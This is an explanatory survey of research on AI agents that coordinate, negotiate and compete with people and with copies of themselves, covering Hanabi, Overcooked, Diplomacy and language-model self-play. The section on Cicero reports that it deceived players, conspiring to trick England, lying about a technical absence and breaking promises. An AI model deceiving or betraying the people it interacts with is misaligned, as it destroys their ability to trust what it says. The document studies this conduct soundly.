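Their example has ten levers. Two strangers each pull one without talking, and they score only if they pull the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. The levers are unlabeled, so the strangers can tell them apart only by point value.

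Two copies of an agent trained by self-play settle on one of the 1-point levers and score 1 every time. As in the road game, agents from separate runs often don't match. Here they match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Self-play that maximizes the team score never settles on the 0.9-point lever.

Other-Play changes the partner. The designer first lists every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged, which here means every way of reshuffling the nine equal levers. In each round of training, the program draws one of these at random and applies it to the copy's choices. It then looks for the policy π that does best on average with the relabelled copy:

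maxπ E_φ [ J(π, φ(π)) ],

where J is the team's score. Suppose the policy pulls the 0.9 lever with probability q and one of the others with probability 1 − q. Reshuffling moves the copy's choice among the nine equal levers to a random place, but it leaves the 0.9 lever where it was. The average score is therefore

0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9.

This is 0.11 if q is 0, about 0.25 if q is one half, and 0.9 if q is 1. The best policy is therefore to always pull the 0.9 lever, and any designer who uses the same method can work this out independently. In the experiment, Other-Play agents settled on the 0.9 lever and coordinated as well with agents from other runs as with their training partners.

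Other-Play doesn't help two drivers who meet on a narrow road, however. Left and right are symmetric, so nothing distinguishes one from the other, and every policy averages 0.5 when paired with a randomly relabelled copy of itself.

### Good scores and disliked teammates

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play on the full version of Hanabi. Players work together to build five coloured piles, each in order from 1 to 5, for up to 25 points. They see their partner's cards but not their own. A player can use a hint to point out all the cards of one colour or number in their partner's hand. Hints are scarce, and three wrongly played cards end the game.

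Self-play agents are good at inventing codes that give a hint more than its literal meaning. In Hanabi, the basic self-play agent averaged 23.97 points with the partner it trained with, but only 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one badly matched pair, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner played its second card instead. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) had already reported that mixed teams of learning agents score only slightly above zero.

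The five colours are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each player during training. This raised the average score with unfamiliar agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

They then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a self-play bot. With the Other-Play bot, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The same self-play bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, so an agent can work well with separately trained programs and still be a poor partner for people.

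Relabelling also doesn't prevent all private codes. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This code treats all the colours alike, so shuffling them doesn't disrupt it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) shows that Other-Play can have several equally good but incompatible solutions, and adds a rule for choosing among them.

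Beating another self-play bot is also a fairly weak test. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, NeurIPS 2021) compared the Other-Play bot with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules that follow common human conventions. Twenty-nine people played three games with each bot, without knowing which was which, and answered questions about their partner.

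The researchers had expected Other-Play to score higher and to be more popular. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.709), though a study of this size could easily miss a modest one. Participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every subjective measure, including trust and teamwork. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found the learned partner unpredictable and unreliable, and disliked playing with it even when the team scored well.

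A likely reason is that SmartBot used conventions many of the players already knew, since most rated themselves as experienced. More experienced players scored higher with SmartBot (a correlation of 0.25), while the correlation for Other-Play, 0.19, was not significant. But the two correlations are too close to support this explanation on their own.

People do like some learned partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) describes a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 people, in which some learned agents earned some of the highest ratings for teamwork. These agents were trained with off-belief learning, which in its simplest form leads an agent to act on what the cards and hints literally reveal, without relying on its partner's habits. A newcomer can therefore follow the agent's play without knowing any secret conventions.

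### A crowd of frozen partners

Other-Play varies the labels but not the partner's skill, and real partners also differ in how well they play. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, addressed both kinds of variation with Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, so that different agents could arrive at different conventions. They saved each agent three times: before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. This gave them 96 partners, ranging from unskilled to expert. Finally, they froze these partners and trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of them. Because the partners could no longer change, the new agent had to adapt to them.

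In Overcooked, the agent did much better when its training included beginners, which were two earlier versions of each partner. With an imitator standing in for a person, the agent and its partner delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when training left out the earlier versions. With a partner that moved at random, they delivered 8.6 soups with the earlier versions in training and 1.0 without them.

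In the human study, 114 participants each played twenty one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest overall, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent that had trained with an imitator of people. That imitator had learned from half of only five recorded games per kitchen, so more human data might still help. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both available pots almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant said some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

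Training with a varied population of agents doesn't work in every game. Hu and colleagues had tried it on Hanabi without much success, and the lever game suggests why. If every agent in the population has learned to pull one of the 1-point levers, a new agent that trains with them has no reason to try the 0.9 lever. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that complicated games may need an unrealistically large population.

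Their method also needs a known, fixed reward. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person who dislikes onions collects only tomatoes in a version of Overcooked that has both. The Fictitious Co-Play agent keeps adding onions, which ruins the person's soup because no order calls for a mixture of the two. All the agent's practice partners had learned to maximise the game's score, so it had never worked with anybody who wanted something else. A designer can add practice partners with unusual preferences, but has to think of those preferences first. In the flatmates' negotiation, finding out what the others want is much of the task.

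### New kitchens, new partners

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They kept ordinary self-play with a single partner but varied the kitchen. Their software can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ different kitchens and ensures that each is solvable. The agents trained for three billion steps across kitchens it generated.

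A simpler game shows why this might help. Two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and earn points for standing on different green squares. If the grid is always the same, a pair can learn "red goes up, blue goes down" and will fail with a partner who learned the reverse. If the starting positions and green squares change every game, that habit is useless, and the players need a rule based on those positions. Separately trained agents are more likely to agree on such a rule, because one way of dividing the squares often requires clearly less travel.

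In tests with unfamiliar partners on the fixed grid, ordinary self-play agents did badly even though they had trained on it. Fictitious Co-Play agents did better there but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained on many grids, but not the fixed one, scored 0.931 on it, where perfect adaptation would score 0.955.

Jha and colleagues also tested their Overcooked agents with people. The agents scored higher than those trained with a population of partners, and participants rated them as better collaborators than agents trained with any of the other methods. So self-play can produce a good partner for people in this game, as long as the game varies enough.

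The result also makes Overcooked a less convincing test of cooperation. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) expanded the agents' training to include situations that an unknown partner might create. It found that most failures with new partners came from unfamiliar situations rather than clashing conventions, which supports the explanation that Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. The paper concludes that the original game isn't suitable for measuring coordination with strangers. Its new version includes tasks where experience of every situation isn't enough to coordinate well, and some where the players have to work out how to signal to each other as they play.

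Recent methods are designed to meet both demands. Zhang and Liang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, train a population of agents across many generated environments, then train a new agent with that population. They test the new agent on partners and environments absent from its training. *CooT* (2025) instead aims for an agent that adjusts to its partner based on their observed play. Its human study still used Overcooked, and each participant played with seven agents in each of three kitchens.

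Whether the gap with human partners has closed depends on the game. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, people scored higher on average with the agent CoMeDi than with an expert human partner. The study had 25 participants and the result was only just significant (p = 0.045), but together with the later work it suggests that self-trained agents can be good partners when both players see everything and the scoring rules are fixed.

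Hanabi remains harder. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) builds stand-ins for human players from more than 100,000 games between people and refines them with reinforcement learning. It tests a range of methods with these stand-ins, including Other-Play's successors and population training, and reports that current methods still have significant difficulty when players can't see everything. It also tests DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Such a model can draw on what people have written about the game, which a purely self-trained agent can't do. R1 dates from January 2025, though, so its results are weak evidence about the much stronger language models released since.

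## What does data on human behaviour add to self-play?

An agent that trains only against copies of itself can't learn which side of the road people drive on, but it can learn this from recordings of traffic. The simplest way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict what people did in each recorded situation and then does the same. A clone picks up human conventions, but it often plays worse than the people it learned from. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the strongest of the Maia chess models, which learned from players rated 1900 to 1999, appears clearly weaker than those players except in very fast games. Strong players plan ahead, and a clone copies their moves without planning.

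Self-play produces good planning and the wrong conventions. Jacob and colleagues wanted to keep the planning and take the conventions from people.

### A price for unusual moves

In their method, piKL, each player looks for the policy π with the highest value of

u(π) − λ D_KL(π ‖ τ).

Here u(π) is the player's expected reward, given what the others do. The anchor policy τ is a clone of human play that stays fixed. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

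D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σₐ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)].

It is zero if π matches the human frequencies exactly and grows when π often picks actions that people rarely pick. λ sets the penalty for departing from human play, in units of reward.

To find such a policy, piKL changes the Hedge rule from matching pennies. In each round of planning, the player sets

π(a) ∝ exp[(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)],

where Q(a) is the average payoff of action a so far, κ is a number that shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If λ is zero, this is ordinary Hedge.

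Suppose an attack in Diplomacy is worth 1.0 and a retreat 0.8, but people attacked in only 5% of such positions, so the human odds of attacking are 1 to 19. When κ is close to zero, the rule multiplies those odds by exp(0.2/λ), because the attack is worth 0.2 more.

| λ | The odds of attacking grow by a factor of | Chance of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 28% |
| 0.01 | about 485 million | almost 100% |

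Calculating the objective at λ = 0.1 confirms the middle row. Always attacking earns 1.0 minus a penalty of 0.30, or 0.70. Copying people exactly earns 0.81 with no penalty. Attacking 28% of the time gives the highest value of the three, 0.83.

On the narrow road, even a small λ can determine which side the agents choose. If people keep right, the penalty biases both copies towards the right from the first round, and the reward for matching strengthens that bias. Agents from separate training runs then all end up on the side that people use.

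Jacob and colleagues prove that the average policy eventually lies within a divergence of D/λ from the anchor, where D is an upper bound on the player's reward. This holds in games with any number of players and any mixture of interests. However, this is a different kind of guarantee from the minimax one. It limits how strangely the agent behaves by human standards, but doesn't establish how well the agent will do when it plays with people.

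In no-press Diplomacy, the version without messages, a small penalty (λ = 0.001) made the agent score slightly higher and predict people's orders better than the same search without a penalty. With λ at 0.1, the agent predicted orders about as accurately as the clone did, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when each played against six clones. DORA, which had learned Diplomacy from scratch, predicted only 29.1% of people's orders.

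### Predicting people and playing better than they do

No single value of λ suits every purpose, as the ultimatum game shows. Suppose the responder's τ matches human behaviour, with about 90% rejection of an offer of 10 euros out of 100, and money is counted in hundreds of euros, so that accepting this offer is worth 0.1. With λ at 0.1, a piKL responder accepts it 23% of the time. A proposer who practises with this responder earns about 21 euros on average by offering 10 and about 55 by offering 45, so it learns to offer 45. With λ at 0.01, the responder almost always accepts 10, so the proposer learns to offer that amount, which would earn it only about 9 euros on average with real people.

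A high λ therefore suits the model of the other players, who are only partly interested in maximising their score. But an agent that also chooses its own moves with a high λ will repeat human mistakes. Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program that followed DORA, sets λ separately for these two purposes. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single λ with a range of values, each representing a type of player. On most turns, the program assumes that any player's λ may be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and computes an equilibrium on that basis. It then chooses its own orders with λ at 0.0001. On the first turn it uses higher values, which make its openings more varied and more human-like.

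Like DORA, the program learns to estimate the value of positions by playing against itself. But the players in its practice games stay close enough to how people play for the estimates to apply to games with people.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High, with different ranges of λ. They tested both in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The organisers paid people by the hour so that nobody had a financial reason to collude. For comparison, the researchers also entered DORA and BRBot, which was trained to do as well as possible against clones of human players. The ranks below cover the 43 participants with at least five games and adjust for the opposition and the starting country.

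| Participant | Games | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Best-ranked person | 13 | 25% ± 6 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

An equal share would be 14.3%, so DORA did about as well as an average participant, while Diplodocus-High scored twice as much. The margins are one standard error, so the gap between those two programs is convincing, but the four-point gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot could easily be luck. Bakhtin and colleagues say this too, and add that the results don't conclusively show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players.

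Some other evidence suggests that modelling people as partly rational works better than practising with clones. In games among programs, Diplodocus-High scored 28% and BRBot 18%, although five of the eight standard opponents used Diplodocus's own planning method, which may have helped it. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that clones blunder more than people do, so a program that trains only against clones learns to rely on those blunders. The haggling program in *Deal or No Deal?* had a similar problem, because the imitator it practised with gave in more readily than people did.

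Three expert players also reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program had played which. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and the one they would most like to work with, but they agreed on little else. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak". One wrote that DORA did not seem to "understand or account for vindictiveness", which a proposer who offers one euro also overlooks.

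### Why a human starting point wears off

Human habits may not last when self-play merely starts from a clone, as the attack and retreat example shows. If an ordinary Hedge learner starts at the human frequencies with no penalty and a step size of 0.5, its odds of attacking grow by a factor of e^(0.1), about 1.1, in every round. It attacks more than half the time after 30 rounds and 99.9% of the time after 100, so starting at the human frequencies only delays the change. In piKL, by contrast, the term λ log τ(a) stays in the formula however long the learner practises.

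Neural networks drift in much the same way. DNVI, a relative of DORA, starts with networks trained on human games and then learns by self-play without a penalty. Bakhtin and colleagues measured how well it predicted human moves during training and found that it moved away from human play, as DORA did. Diplodocus-High, by contrast, became much stronger while still predicting human moves accurately. In the games among programs, DNVI scored 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%. A variant that continued to draw on moves suggested by the original human-trained network during self-play scored 20%, still well below Diplodocus.

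The agent that was initialised from human data and did well among SearchBots belongs to the same family, so nothing in its training would have stopped it from losing its human conventions.

### How Cicero planned and talked

In ordinary Diplomacy, players send each other private messages before every turn, and their agreements are not binding. A program needs to understand and write English and connect it to a plan. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) presented Cicero, which handles planning and dialogue in separate parts.

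The planning part decides what to do and what to ask of others:

1. A model trained on human games reads the board and the conversation, and predicts what each player would typically do. These predictions are the anchor policies.
2. piKL adjusts the predictions for each player's interests. A promise makes an action more likely, but less so if the player would gain by breaking it.
3. Cicero chooses its own best response, with a smaller λ than it used for the others.
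4. For each conversation it forms an "intent", which consists of its own planned orders and the orders it would like from its partner. It considers only orders that the partner is reasonably likely to give.

The dialogue part is a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on messages from 40,408 human games. It turns the intent into a message. Filters then discard messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent, or would hurt Cicero's position, for instance by telling a victim about an attack. Cicero repeats the whole process whenever it sends or receives a message.

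In one example, Cicero is playing France and sends England a message proposing that they stop fighting. If England agrees and offers to withdraw, Cicero predicts a withdrawal with 85% probability and pulls back its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack with about 90% probability and attacks first. If England agrees only on condition that France leave two territories undefended, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps its armies where they are.

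This division avoids the private codes that appeared when two negotiating programs trained each other. Cicero's planner learned by self-play, with a penalty for unusual play, but those games contained no conversations. The language model learned only from people, so no reward encouraged it to depart from their English. Connecting it to the plan also made its messages more sensible. Experts judged 93% of them consistent with Cicero's planned moves, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board.

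Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero anonymously in 40 games of an online league, against 82 people who didn't know they were playing with a program. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double its opponents' 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Negotiations lasted five minutes a turn, and the researchers suspect that this time pressure helped hide its mistakes.

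### Whether Cicero kept its word

Cicero's developers described it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, disputes this and calls some of Cicero's deception premeditated. In one example, Cicero plays France and conspires with Germany to trick England. Once England believes that France is protecting the North Sea, Cicero tells Germany that they are ready to attack. In another, Cicero lies about its absence after a technical failure kept it offline for ten minutes.

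Cicero can break promises even though its messages follow its plans. It replans after every message, so it may abandon an order it had promised and planned to give. Its intents for later turns come from a model that imitates people, not from the planner, so a promise about next year may reflect only what a human player would say and do in that position. Cicero also doesn't account for how a betrayal would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

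*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later measured how often this happened in 24 games where two to four people played alongside several copies of Cicero. Before each negotiation, people entered their planned moves. A program then extracted promised moves from the messages and compared them with the final orders.

| | Cicero to people | People to people |
|---|---|---|
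| Messages with a broken promise | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages that the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word about half as often as people did, yet they suspected it twice as often as they suspected each other. The rates of broken promises are rough, since only about half the cases the program flagged were real, and it couldn't detect a betrayed alliance unless somebody had promised a specific move. Cicero's low rate also doesn't refute *AI Deception*, because a single well-timed betrayal can decide a game.

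People may have distrusted Cicero partly because they knew that programs were playing, and they became good at spotting them. They also marked about 5% of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think this was because people assumed that a program wouldn't hold a grudge.

Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, so persuasion doesn't explain its success. In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played each other, and three of the seven could send messages. The most useful kind of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which could be chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. No people played in these games, and people might have punished silence. But the results suggest that human data helped Cicero mostly by helping it predict what other players would do, and much less by helping it persuade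 them.

### Language models as a store of conventions

Few activities have an archive like the 40,000 games of Diplomacy used to train Cicero. There is no comparable record of flatmates dividing up the rent, for example. Large language models offer a more general substitute. Training a model to predict text from the internet is behavioural cloning on a huge scale, and the text includes people haggling, apologising, splitting bills and complaining about those who don't pay. A copy of such a model can already write English and use words like "deal" with their usual meaning. Self-play may not preserve these conventions, given the drift in Diplomacy.

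Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the game of books, hats and balls that Lewis and colleagues had used. They changed the reward so that they could adjust how far the players' interests conflict. If one player's items are worth X points to her and the other's are worth Y to him, her reward is

R = X + λY,

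and his is Y + λX. This λ has nothing to do with the one in piKL. Suppose a deal gives her 7 points and him 5:

| λ | Version | Her reward | His reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperative | 12 | 12 |
| 0 | Semi-competitive (the original game) | 7 | 5 |
| −1 | Strictly competitive | 2 | −2 |

After talking, each player privately submits a list of the items it will take, and the two lists must add up to exactly the items on offer. As in the original game, players who fail to agree get zero.

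The training method is simpler than most reinforcement learning. Two copies of the model play 500 games, which gives 1,000 transcripts, one from each player's side. The researchers discard every transcript with a reward at or below the average and train the model to imitate the rest. They repeat this up to ten times. The model sees no examples of people playing the game, and the training includes no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

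Liao and colleagues tested the results with people by recruiting workers online and paying them for every point they earned. The workers played 1,175 games. In the table, the scores after training are the highest the model reached, while the shares of games that ended in a deal come from before training and after the tenth round. Cooperative scores are higher partly because they count both players' points.

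| Version and partner | Score before | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Semi-competitive, with people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, with a copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Lewis and colleagues found that self-play made their program reach fewer deals with people. After self-play, GPT-3.5 reached many more, and people could still understand it. It also became more truthful. According to GPT-4, which checked the transcripts, the share of messages that misstated the model's values, proposed impossible divisions or contradicted an agreement fell from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive version of the game.

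But the model played very poorly before training. It invented items, submitted invalid lists and sent messages in the wrong format. The average reward in the first round was 0.4, so any deal worth even one point beat it, and the filter mainly selected games that the model had managed to finish. Without any training on the game, GPT-4 playing with a copy of itself scored 4.3 in the semi-competitive version and 8.8 in the cooperative one.

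To check whether the model had also learned to bargain, Liao and colleagues calculated the correlation between the number of training rounds and the model's score in semi-competitive games. When it played people, the correlation was 0.29 over all games but −0.04 in games that ended in a deal. So with training the model reached agreements more often, but didn't score higher in them. When it played copies of itself, the correlation in games that ended in a deal was still 0.34, so whatever it had learned about getting better deals from itself didn't work on people.

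After training, only 49% of the model's semi-competitive games with people and 38% of its cooperative ones ended in a Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning that neither player could have gained without the other losing. When copies of the model played each other in the cooperative version, where players had every reason to share information and find the best division, 90% of games ended in such an outcome.

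In the semi-competitive version, GPT-3.5 trained on only 300 successful games between people scored 4.8 with people, about the same as after self-play alone. Two rounds of self-play then raised the score to 5.7, but a third lowered it to 5.5. In the cooperative version, the initial training used games generated by GPT-4. Self-play then raised the score with people from 11.0 to 11.7, but it had dropped to 10.5 by the third round.

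### The version that should have been easiest

The strictly competitive version is a two-player zero-sum game, the kind for which self-play has a guarantee, yet it was the only version in which training failed. Copies of the model agreed with each other more and more often, but the model did not improve against GPT-4. In preliminary tests, it failed to reach a deal in about 95% of its games with people.

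It had learned a private convention of submitting the list of items that its *opponent* should get, which works only if both players do it. Suppose they agree that the first player takes three books and the second takes two hats. If both follow the convention, the first submits two hats and the second submits three books, and the lists still add up. If only the first follows it, both submit two hats and there is no deal.

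The minimax theorem doesn't rule this out, since training a model to imitate its own above-average transcripts for ten rounds need not produce an equilibrium policy. Positive scores were rare in this version, so the researchers also kept zero-scoring games that ended in a deal. With so few useful examples, accidental behaviour that led to agreements could spread. Liao and colleagues conclude that the method only works if the model already plays in the desired way reasonably often.

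They suggest several reasons why the other two versions went better. Ten rounds may be too few for harmful habits to develop, and stronger language models may resist them better. A language model may also behave more like a population than a single player, since it learned from many people's writing. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the last might not hold if training makes the model more uniform. In the semi-competitive version, the model's conversations became shorter and its vocabulary shrank.

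### Newer models

Current models can already do much of what GPT-3.5 learned from practice, such as following the format and not inventing hats. An experiment with these models would therefore be a better test of whether self-play teaches bargaining.

Recent work has moved towards other training arrangements. In *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), a model learns Deal or No Deal by negotiating with a separate agent, and the designers prompt both to discuss their preferences before proposing a division. *IB-RL* (2026) rewards a negotiator only for its own points, but its prompt includes the advice that a moderate deal is better than none. Such instructions supply some of what Lewis and colleagues' program failed to learn from practice. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026) does use self-play, in a game where players with private valuations trade five kinds of resources.

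In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people played against language models in a game of conquest with secret objectives and non-binding private deals. People preferred simpler deals and were significantly less reliable partners than the models. They accepted an offer without making a counteroffer 56.3% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the models. Changing the models' prompts to reflect these findings raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. A model that practises only with copies of itself would adapt to partners that haggle less and keep their word more often than people do.

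## Do skills learned in social games carry over to other settings?

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on the same kind of task it had practised, dividing books, hats and balls. A program meant to settle the flatmates' rent couldn't practise on that task, because it produces no score. The program would have to practise on games that do produce a score, then apply what it learned to the rent.

### "Something out of nothing"

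OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called self-play "a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in a June 2017 update to his colleagues, now public in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He argued that agents in self-play always face rivals about as clever as themselves, so the challenge suits their level, as it does among children. He also argued that self-play produces "something out of nothing", because the best strategy can be immensely complex even when the rules are simple. A month later he predicted that once enough computing power was available, two to four years of experiments in "a competitive multiagent simulation" would yield the right algorithm for AGI.

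By November 2025 he expected much less. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said self-play had attracted him because it needs computing power but no data. But he called its older form, in which agents compete against each other, "too narrow" and good only for "negotiation, conflict, certain social skills, strategizing". He thinks self-play is now used in related setups, such as debate between models, or a judge model with an incentive to find mistakes in another model's work.

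If he is right, practice in games should improve mathematical skills only a little and social skills a fair amount. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't fit either prediction neatly.

### From card games to mathematics

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. One model plays both sides, writes out its reasoning before each move and receives a reward only at the end of the game.

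The two seats are not equally good, since whoever moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage. The researchers therefore keep a running average b of the results for each game G and each seat p, and give every move in a game the credit

A = R − b(G, p),

where R is that seat's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. If the first player averages 0.4, a win from that seat earns a credit of 0.6. The second player then averages −0.4, so a win from there earns 1.4. Without this correction, the models gave up reasoning after about 200 training steps and wrote empty thoughts.

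Liu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The training had included no material from these tests. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The expert games in the imitation runs came from a larger Qwen model.

| Training | Average on the eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating expert games of Kuhn poker | 37.4% |
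| Imitating expert games of all three kinds | 39.7% |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5% |

Reinforcement learning against fixed opponents also did worse than self-play, so practising against an opponent that keeps improving seems to matter. The researchers found habits in the models' written reasoning that are useful both at cards and in mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

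This suggests that self-play is less narrow than Sutskever thought, but it is weak evidence about social skills. Kuhn poker alone produced nearly all of the gain, and its players don't converse. The gain also depended on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, gained only 2 points. Qwen3-4B-Base had no such training, so some of its larger gain may come from learning to work through a question and give an answer at all, much as GPT-3.5 improved at haggling mainly by learning to finish a game.

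In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) added a cooperative game, Hanabi. They trained Qwen3-4B by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, then tested it on a harder game related to each. The model trained on all three improved by 28.7% at Leduc hold 'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% at a fuller version of Hanabi. However, the Hanabi test paired the model with a copy of itself, and earlier Hanabi agents that played well with their own copies failed with unfamiliar partners.

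Yuan and colleagues also had several copies of the trained model solve problems together, by debating in one system and cooperating in the other. Models trained on competitive games did best in the debates, and the one trained on Hanabi did best in the cooperative system, so the training helped most where the system's structure was similar to the game's. The gains averaged 3.5% over all the tests. The largest was 10% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but that is a difference of three problems out of 30. In the debates, the untrained model averaged 72.5%, the SPIRAL model 73.4% and the tic-tac-toe specialist 75.0%.

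### Free talk with a fixed winner

Hidden-role games combine conversation, as among the flatmates, with a fixed result, as in poker. In the version of Werewolves that researchers used, two of the six players are secretly werewolves and know each other's role. Each night they choose a villager to kill, and each day every surviving player speaks once before they all vote on whom to execute. The villagers win once every werewolf is dead, and the werewolves win once the villagers no longer outnumber them. Players may say anything, but a program can determine the winner from the deaths alone, so training doesn't need an LLM judge to rate the conversation. Such a judge would be expensive, noisy and open to exploitation.

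In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three social games and kept three others for testing.

| Game | Used for | What the hidden side conceals |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two players are werewolves |
| Undercover | Training | Two players hold a different secret word from the other four, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner" |
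| Insider | Training | One player already knows the word that the others are trying to guess |
| Spyfall | Testing | One player doesn't know the location that the other three share |
| Resistance | Testing | Two of the five players are spies who sabotage missions |
| Chameleon | Testing | One player doesn't know the secret word and has to bluff |

The model first learned to imitate turns from games that three stronger models had won. One of them, Google's Gemma-3-27B, was also its later opponent. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model took one seat, frozen copies of the imitator sat in its teammates' seats, and Gemma played the other team. Each starting position was the basis for eight separate games. The model's credit for game i was

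Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r lists the eight results. If the model's team wins two of the eight, each win earns about 1.7 and each loss about −0.6. If it wins or loses all eight, there is nothing to learn from them.

Every turn the model took in a game gets the same credit, so a shrewd accusation is penalized if the game was lost. Comparing games with the same roles does, however, remove the effect of chance in role assignment. A KL penalty like piKL's also keeps the model close to the imitator, although the imitator learned from games played by other language models, not by people.

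### What carried over to new games

The table shows how often the model's team beat Gemma in 360 games of each kind. The playbook is written advice that GPT-5 compiled from the untrained model's games.

| Qwen3-4B | Trained games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with a playbook in its prompt | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
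| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |

Imitation raised the win rate by 23 points in the games the model trained on but by only 1 point in the others, so the skills it taught were mostly specific to the trained games. Reinforcement learning raised the win rate in both sets of games, so feedback on the final win or loss was enough to teach the model skills that carried over to rules it had never practised.

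The 54.4% overstates the likely gain, because He and colleagues chose that version of the model for doing best on the held-out games. When they repeated the training, the held-out win rate reached 51.4% after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% by update 180, slightly below the untrained model. They also ran ten lighter versions of the training, each with a stopping point set in advance. All ten had a higher held-out win rate than the imitator, averaging 45.8%. A gain of about 6 points is therefore a better estimate than 15. The gains for models with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters were similar, at 4 and 7 points.

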